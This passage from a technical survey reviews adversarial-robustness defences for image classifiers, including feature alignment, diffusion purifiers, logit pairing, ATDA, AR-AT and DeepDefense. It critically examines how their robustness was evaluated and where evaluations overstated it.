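Wang, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Robust Features for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, keep the decoder but apply it to features. Three encoders divide a classifier's features into a robust part, which should stay the same under attack, a non-robust part, which predicts the right class for natural pictures and a wrong one for adversarial examples, and a domain-specific part, which shows whether an attack took place. The decoder reconstructs the original features from all three parts, so that no information is lost. A discriminator is trained to tell from each part whether the input was natural or adversarial. The first two encoders are trained to make this harder, and the third to make it easier. A separate penalty on the angle between the robust features of a natural picture and those of its adversarial version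 aligns them pair by pair. This is direct regularisation, and the pairwise penalty also works against swaps.

The robust features gave 83.52% natural accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 53.64% under AutoAttack, averaged over five runs. TRADES had 52.70% under AutoAttack in the same comparison. Accuracy was about four points lower under AutoAttack than under 20-step PGD, a gap similar to DIAL's, so there is no sign of serious gradient masking. But Wang and colleagues drew the perturbation budget for training at random between 8 and 12 on the 0-to-255 scale. Training at a larger budget than the test's could by itself raise robustness and lower natural accuracy, so the one-point lead over TRADES is weak evidence that separating the features helps.

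Wang and colleagues report that the discriminator, using the domain-specific part, recognised every natural picture and 99.86% of adversarial examples. They therefore suggest sending pictures the discriminator judges natural to an undefended classifier and the rest to the robust one. This raises natural accuracy to 96.20% and lowers accuracy under PGD only from 57.97% to 57.88%.

These figures assume an attacker who ignores the discriminator. An adaptive attacker would look for a perturbation that the discriminator accepts as natural, because the picture would then go to the undefended classifier, which has 0% accuracy under PGD. If this worked for half the pictures and the classifier got all of those wrong, the system's accuracy under attack would be about 29%. Wang and colleagues report no such attack. Their design is riskier than GanDef-Comb, where an input that gets past the detector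 still goes to a robust classifier.

### Diffusion models as purifiers

Diffusion models have largely replaced GANs in research on cleaning inputs, now usually called adversarial purification. A diffusion purifier adds enough random noise to the picture to drown out much of the perturbation, then removes the noise in many small steps with a network trained on natural pictures. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) describes the same shift from GANs and similar models, and finds the newer purifiers particularly vulnerable to adaptive attacks that compute accurate gradients.

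Accurate gradients are hard for an attacker to compute. Backpropagating through every denoising step, sometimes several hundred, takes a lot of memory. Because the noise is random, the attacker also has to average the gradient over several runs. As with Defense-GAN, this difficulty can make a purifier look more robust than it is.

*AMRM-Pure* (2026) cites several studies in which AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of diffusion purifiers for this reason. Its main tests use 200 steps of PGD with exact gradients, averaged over 20 runs of the purifier at each step. Its comparison with adversarial training, however, uses AutoAttack with full gradients, which may favour the purifier.

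Other evaluations save computation in ways that affect the result. *NADD* (2026) measures robust accuracy on 512 test pictures. At 50% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is about 4.3 points either way, compared with one point for all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures, so small differences between purifiers could easily be due to chance. *PurSAMERE* (2026) avoids randomness by using a deterministic purifier, and gives the attacker the classifier, the purifier and the random seed. But its attack, BPDA, uses an approximate gradient, so the evaluation has the same limitation as the CIFAR-10 test of ARN.

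*Keep It Real* (2025) reports how much computation two attacks on diffusion purifiers took. The first involved training a separate network on pairs of pictures from before and after purification, and took about 2,000 GPU-hours. The second, on a weaker purifier with only nine denoising steps, could use the gradient through the whole defence and succeeded after two days on two high-end GPUs. The purifier's randomness also complicated the scoring, because it sometimes caused errors on pictures that the classifier otherwise got right.

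*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) applies purifiers to the web pages that an AI agent views as images. The attack differentiates through the purifier's denoising steps and averages over its random draws, and the paper includes two useful checks on it. The first extended the attack to 180 steps and added a run of Auto-PGD. This lowered accuracy by 2.5 points for one purifier but by 15 for another, so the original attack had stopped too early on the second purifier. The second check raised the perturbation budget to 128/255 on the 0-to-1 scale, enough to turn an entire page grey, and the two purifiers still had 30% and 35% accuracy. Lucky guesses could explain part of that, and the test covered only ten pages, but the attack may also have missed perturbations that work.

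## Matching features without a discriminator

A discriminator brings natural and adversarial features together indirectly, because it must learn what separates the two groups before the classifier can remove the difference. A simpler approach is to add a measure of the distance between the features directly to the loss. TRADES does something similar with output probabilities. The measure can compare each picture with its own perturbed copy, or natural and adversarial examples as two groups.

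### Pairs and distributions

Suppose the feature is a single number, and the classifier answers "cat" below 3 and "dog" above it. Two natural cats have features 1 and 2, and two natural dogs have 4 and 5. Three different attacks could move them as follows:

| | Shuffle within each class | Swap across the boundary | Small shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats under attack | 2, 1 | 1, 4 | 1.5, 2.5 |
| Dogs under attack | 5, 4 | 2, 5 | 4.5, 5.5 |
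| Best discriminator's accuracy, without the class | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Best discriminator's accuracy, with the class | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Mean squared distance within pairs | 1 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Classifier's accuracy under attack | 100% | 50% | 100% |

The first two attacks leave the same four numbers, 1, 2, 4 and 5, so a comparison that ignores the class cannot detect the swap. A discriminator that receives the class detects the swap, but it reacts even more strongly to the harmless shift. (With thousands of pictures the shifted groups would overlap and be harder to separate.)

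Only the pairwise distance is largest for the swap. If it is zero for every pair, the distributions match and no prediction has changed. But it is also four times as large for the shuffle as for the shift, although neither causes an error. A pairwise penalty is therefore stricter than robustness requires, and a network may lose some accuracy in minimising it.

### Adversarial logit pairing and its retest

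Adversarial logit pairing applies the pairwise idea to the logits. Kannan and colleagues point out that ordinary adversarial training teaches the network that a perturbed cat is a cat, but not that it is a version of one particular cat picture. For a batch of $m$ pictures $x_i$ with adversarial examples $x_i'$, their method minimises

$$J + \lambda\,\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\|f(x_i)-f(x_i')\|_2^2,$$

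where $f$ gives the logits and $J$ is the classification loss on a mixture of natural and PGD examples. This is stricter than the KL penalty in TRADES. The logits $(4,0)$ and $(7,3)$ give identical probabilities, so their KL divergence is zero, but their squared distance is 18. Kannan and colleagues also tried a KL penalty and found that logit pairing worked consistently better on MNIST.

Compared with training on the mixture alone, logit pairing raised accuracy under PGD from 93.2% to 96.4% on MNIST, at a budget of 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale, and from 44.4% to 46.9% on SVHN at 12/255. The claim that attracted attention was for ImageNet. At a budget of 16/255, accuracy rose from 3.9% to 27.9%, with a natural accuracy of 72%. (The abstract gives the starting point as 1.5%, which is the figure for an older defence.)

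All the ImageNet attacks were targeted, which means they tried to make the network choose a particular wrong class, either a random one or the least likely. This is harder than causing just any error. The attacks also took at most 10 steps of at most 2/255, too few to cross the whole budget, which takes 16 steps. Transferred attacks did less damage than the white-box ones, leaving 46.7% accuracy, so one of the usual warning signs was absent.

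Four months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye attacked the ImageNet models that Kannan and colleagues had released (*Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, 2018). Raising the number of PGD steps from 20, the default in the released code, to 100 significantly lowered accuracy. They then ran their own PGD for up to 1,000 steps. At the same budget of 16/255, the targeted attack produced the chosen wrong class for 98.6% of pictures and left 0.6% classified correctly. An untargeted attack left 0.1% classified correctly, about the same as for a network with no defence.

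Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but told Engstrom and colleagues that the published figures came from other, unreleased models. The retest therefore does not directly refute the 27.9% figure, but nobody outside the original group could check the models behind it. The retest does show that models trained with this method can have almost no robustness.

Engstrom and colleagues identify two departures from the min-max problem of adversarial training. The loss includes natural examples, and the training attack is targeted, so it no longer maximises the loss. The first is unlikely to be the main problem, since TRADES also trains on natural examples and performs well under AutoAttack. The weak training attack is a more plausible cause, because the network can lower both the classification loss and the pairing penalty by making that attack fail, as it can in A3T.

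The loss surface fits this explanation. Around some images, it was bumpier than an undefended network's, and PGD needed more steps but still succeeded. Mosbach and colleagues found similar surfaces for the two versions of logit pairing that train on noise.

### ATDA

Song, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving the Generalization of Adversarial Training with Domain Adaptation*, compare the two groups through fixed statistics. They designed their method, ATDA, for training with FGSM, which saves computation but produces a narrow set of examples. FGSM generally moves every pixel by the full budget, so training never includes the smaller perturbations inside it. They treat this as domain adaptation with too few examples from the target domain.

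ATDA works on the logits. Let $\mu$ and $\mu'$ be the average logit vectors of the natural and adversarial examples in a batch, $C$ and $C'$ their covariance matrices, which record how the logits vary together, and $k$ the number of classes. Two of its penalties are

$$L_{\text{mean}} = \frac1k\|\mu-\mu'\|_1, \qquad L_{\text{cov}} = \frac1{k^2}\|C-C'\|_1,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of absolute values. Song and colleagues assume that the logits in each domain follow a multivariate normal distribution, which its mean and covariance determine completely. Under that assumption, bringing both penalties to zero makes the distributions identical.

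The assumption is doubtful for a good classifier, whose logits should form one cluster per class. Suppose two cats both have feature 1 and two dogs both have feature 5, so the mean is 3 and the variance is 4. An attack moves the four features to 0.17, 3, 3 and 5.83. The mean and variance are unchanged, so ATDA's two penalties are zero, even though one cat and one dog could now lie on the decision boundary. A discriminator would easily distinguish the original features from the attacked ones.

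Song and colleagues acknowledge that even perfect alignment does not guarantee that pictures of the same class end up close together. ATDA therefore has a third penalty, which uses the labels. It keeps a centre for each class, calculated from natural and adversarial logits together, and for every picture and every wrong class it adds

$$\log\big(1+e^{\,a-b}\big),$$

where $a$ is the distance to the picture's own class centre and $b$ the distance to the wrong one. In the earlier example, put the cat centre at 1.5 and the dog centre at 4.5. The natural cat at 2 has a penalty of 0.13. If the attack moves it to 4, the penalty is 2.13, but if the attack only shuffles it to 1, the penalty is 0.05. Like the discriminator in Adversarial Feature Desensitization, this term detects swaps between classes and does not object to a shuffle within one.

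### ATDA in the DIAL comparison

Levi and colleagues compared ATDA with their own method, DIAL-CE, which also trains on the labels of both natural and adversarial examples but uses a discriminator instead of ATDA's penalties. On CIFAR-10, with WRN-34-10 and a perturbation budget of 0.031 on the 0-to-1 scale, they report 76.91% natural accuracy and 40.08% accuracy under AutoAttack for ATDA, compared with 89.59% and 49.85% for DIAL-CE.

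ATDA did worse than it should have done even with no alignment at all, so the gap of nearly ten points under AutoAttack is not decisive. The DIAL ablation implies that DIAL-CE without its discriminator would have about 51.8% accuracy under 20-step PGD, while ATDA had 43.27%. Either ATDA's penalties did serious harm or its training differed in some other way. Levi and colleagues do not say whether they trained ATDA on FGSM or PGD examples. A weaker training attack could explain the lower robustness, but it would normally raise natural accuracy, and ATDA's is about 11 points below the ablated network's. Badly chosen penalty weights would explain both results better.

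On MNIST, in the same paper, ATDA did well:

| Training | Natural | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 99.41% | 88.50% |
| TRADES | 99.48% | 92.79% |
| ATDA | 98.72% | 93.31% |
| DIAL-CE | 99.52% | 93.43% |
| DIAL-KL | 99.46% | 93.68% |

Here the budget is 0.3, and matching fixed statistics comes within 0.4 points of the best discriminator under AutoAttack. The CIFAR-10 result is therefore much stronger evidence against that particular ATDA network than against matching statistics in general. The earlier test by Liu and colleagues found no benefit from ATDA's penalties, but it did not include a discriminator.

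### When the penalty opposes the classifier

As a next step, Kannan and colleagues suggested pairing inner features instead of logits. Waseda and colleagues studied a feature penalty that does this using the cosine distance between natural and adversarial features. The penalty's gradient often conflicted with the gradient of the classification loss.

Two losses conflict on a set of weights when the dot product of their gradients is negative, because a small gradient descent step on one then raises the other. Suppose a network has two weights, and the gradient is $(2,1)$ for the classification loss and $(-3,1)$ for the penalty. The dot product is $-5$. The gradients sum to $(-1,2)$, which is at right angles to the classification gradient, so to a first approximation a descent step on the summed loss does not improve classification.

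The conflict came mainly from the pull on the natural features. In the four-picture example, the swap moved a cat from 2 to 4. A symmetric penalty pulls both features towards the decision boundary at 3, although the natural one was already correct. Waseda and colleagues separate the two pulls by writing

$$\mathrm{Dist}(z',z) = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{Dist}\big(z',\mathrm{sg}(z)\big) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{Dist}\big(\mathrm{sg}(z'),z\big),$$

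where $z$ and $z'$ are the natural and adversarial features and sg, for "stop-gradient", treats its argument as a constant during backpropagation. (The equation describes the gradients. As plain numbers, both terms equal the distance itself.) They keep only the first term.

The remedy works on the gradients, but robustness depends more on the separate batch-normalisation layers discussed with DIAL. These are the results for WRN-34-10 at a budget of 8/255. Gradient similarity is the cosine between the gradients of the classification loss and the penalty:

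| Dataset | Stop-gradient | Separate normalisation | Natural | AutoAttack | Gradient similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | no | no | 86.25% | 41.17% | 0.03 |
| | yes | no | 86.60% | 42.04% | 0.31 |
| | no | yes | 87.13% | 47.31% | 0.01 |
| | yes | yes | 88.27% | 47.98% | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-100 | no | no | 61.70% | 20.72% | −0.01 |
| | yes | no | 61.82% | 19.76% | 0.38 |
| | no | yes | 62.72% | 24.32% | 0.00 |
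| | yes | yes | 67.87% | 24.46% | 0.22 |

Separate normalisation adds 6.1 and 3.6 points under AutoAttack while the gradient similarity stays near zero. The stop-gradient raises the similarity every time but changes accuracy under AutoAttack by less than one point. It improves natural accuracy more clearly, by five points on CIFAR-100, but only when the normalisation layers are separate. Judging by these numbers, gradient conflict explains part of the natural accuracy lost to an invariance penalty but very little of the lost robustness.

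TRADES has the same conflict. Waseda and colleagues built an asymmetric version of it with a stop-gradient, separate normalisation and an extra classification loss on adversarial examples. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, natural accuracy rose from 81.25% to 85.62%, while accuracy under AutoAttack was almost unchanged, going from 48.54% to 48.58%. Removing the stop-gradient lowered natural accuracy to 82.13%, and removing the separate normalisation lowered it to 80.90%, though each removal slightly increased robustness.

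The finished method, AR-AT, still uses a second network, a small predictor with two linear layers. The predictor maps the adversarial features to an estimate of the natural ones, and the penalty applies to its output. Unlike a discriminator, it trains towards the same goal as the classifier. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, adding the predictor raised natural accuracy by 0.8 or 1.7 points, depending on the table in the paper, and left accuracy under AutoAttack unchanged.

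Waseda and colleagues also measured how similar the features became. The table gives the cosine similarity between natural and adversarial features just before the last layer, again for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Feature similarity | Natural | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 0.9423 | 83.77% | 42.42% |
| Symmetric feature penalty | 0.9985 | 82.93% | 46.50% |
| TRADES | 0.9693 | 81.25% | 48.54% |
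| LBGAT | 0.9236 | 85.00% | 48.85% |
| AR-AT | 0.9450 | 87.82% | 49.02% |

The network with the most similar features is less robust than three of the others, while LBGAT, whose features are the least similar, is one of the most robust. AR-AT is almost seven points more robust than ordinary adversarial training, although its features are hardly more similar. Cosine similarity is an imperfect measure because it can be high even between classes. If cats had the features $(10,1)$ and dogs $(10,2)$, their similarity would be 0.995. A plot of the symmetric network's features does show poorly separated classes. Even so, the results do not support the idea that making features more similar, by itself, makes a classifier more robust.

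### DeepDefense

A more recent method drops the comparison between natural and adversarial features altogether. Lin, Yeap and Kiringa (2025), in *DeepDefense*, train only on natural pictures and align each layer's features with the gradient of the loss. If $F_i$ are the features of layer $i$ and $g_i$ is the gradient of the classification loss with respect to them, the method minimises

$$L + \sum_i \beta_i\left(1 - \frac{g_i\cdot F_i}{\|g_i\|\,\|F_i\|}\right),$$

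where $\beta_i$ sets the strength of the penalty at each layer. The argument is easiest to follow for the input picture. A small perturbation $\delta$ changes the loss by about $g\cdot\delta$. If the gradient $g$ points in the same direction as the picture $x$, any perturbation at right angles to $x$ leaves the loss almost unchanged. Lin and colleagues consider these the dangerous perturbations, because one parallel to $x$ mostly rescales what is already there.

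An attacker can, however, choose a perturbation that is not at right angles to the picture. For example, a picture with two pixels on the −1-to-1 scale, $x = (0.6,-0.8)$, might have the perfectly aligned gradient $(3,-4)$. The perturbation $(0.08, 0.06)$ is at right angles to $x$ and changes the loss by $0.24-0.24=0$. An FGSM step with a budget of 0.1 is $(0.1,-0.1)$, which raises the loss by 0.7. An unaligned gradient of the same length, $(5,0)$, would allow a rise of only 0.5. The penalty controls the gradient's direction but not its size, and how much an attack with a per-pixel limit raises the loss depends on the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components.

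The alignment also generalises poorly to new images. In the version with penalties on three layers, the cosine was about 0.94 on training images but 0.52 to 0.54 on test images. At a cosine of 0.54, the component of the gradient perpendicular to the features has 84% of the gradient's length.

Lin and colleagues tested small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked only pictures that all the compared networks had classified correctly. The figures are averages over five training runs:

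| Attack | No defence | Adversarial training | DeepDefense |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 27.42% | 53.17% | 77.86% |
| PGD | 8.28% | 24.62% | 74.57% |
| Auto-PGD | 0.12% | 42.52% | 57.82% |
| Auto-PGD, targeted | 0.00% | 28.04% | 19.35% |
| Square | 8.13% | 27.90% | 57.25% |
| AutoAttack | 86.34% | 87.53% | 86.54% |

The AutoAttack row cannot be right if AutoAttack used the same budget as the other attacks. One of its four attacks, targeted Auto-PGD, reduced the undefended network's accuracy to zero on its own, so the combined figure should be zero too. Most likely, the run was faulty or used a much smaller budget. The table gives no budgets, and Lin and colleagues say only that the settings were identical across models.

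The other rows show signs of gradient masking. Square uses no gradients, yet it lowers DeepDefense's accuracy 17 points further than PGD does. The abstract claims leads over adversarial training of 15.2 points under Auto-PGD and 24.7 under FGSM, but under targeted Auto-PGD, the strongest attack in the table, DeepDefense's accuracy falls to 19.35%, almost nine points below adversarial training. Lin and colleagues concede that regularising gradients probably gives little protection against unstructured attacks that do not use gradients, since all their networks were similarly vulnerable to a one-pixel attack.

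A properly run AutoAttack at the same budget would reduce DeepDefense's accuracy to at most 19.35% on these preselected images, and lower on the whole test set. DeepDefense's results are therefore not evidence that aligning features can replace adversarial examples in training.

### The comparison that is missing

The remaining evidence comparing discriminators with direct penalties is mixed. On MNIST, Bashivan and colleagues found that a plain feature distance did much worse than their discriminator. On CIFAR-10, AR-AT matches or exceeds the published results of some discriminator methods, but Waseda and colleagues did not train any network with a discriminator.

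Setting AR-AT beside DIAL across papers does not settle the matter, even though both used WRN-34-10 and nearly the same budget. Levi and colleagues report 51.52% under AutoAttack for ordinary adversarial training, while Waseda and colleagues report 46.26%. Measuring each method against the baselines in its own paper gives these differences under AutoAttack:

| Method | Against adversarial training | Against TRADES |
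|---|---|---|
| AR-AT (direct penalty) | +4.51 | −0.98 |
| DIAL-KL (discriminator) | +2.23 | +0.67 |

The direct penalty looks better against one baseline and the discriminator against the other.

A fair test would train the same network on the same PGD examples with the same classification loss, and change only the alignment term. It would compare versions with no alignment, a pairwise feature penalty, fixed statistics and a discriminator, each tuned with equal effort and tested under AutoAttack. Each version should also be run with both shared and separate normalisation layers, because that choice alone made a six-point difference on CIFAR-10.

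The differences are likely to be small. If results vary between runs with a standard deviation of about half a point, as they did for AR-AT, detecting a gap of 0.67 points takes about five runs of each version. Waseda and colleagues trained AR-AT on this network in roughly 10 hours on A100 GPUs, so the 40 runs would take about 400 hours.
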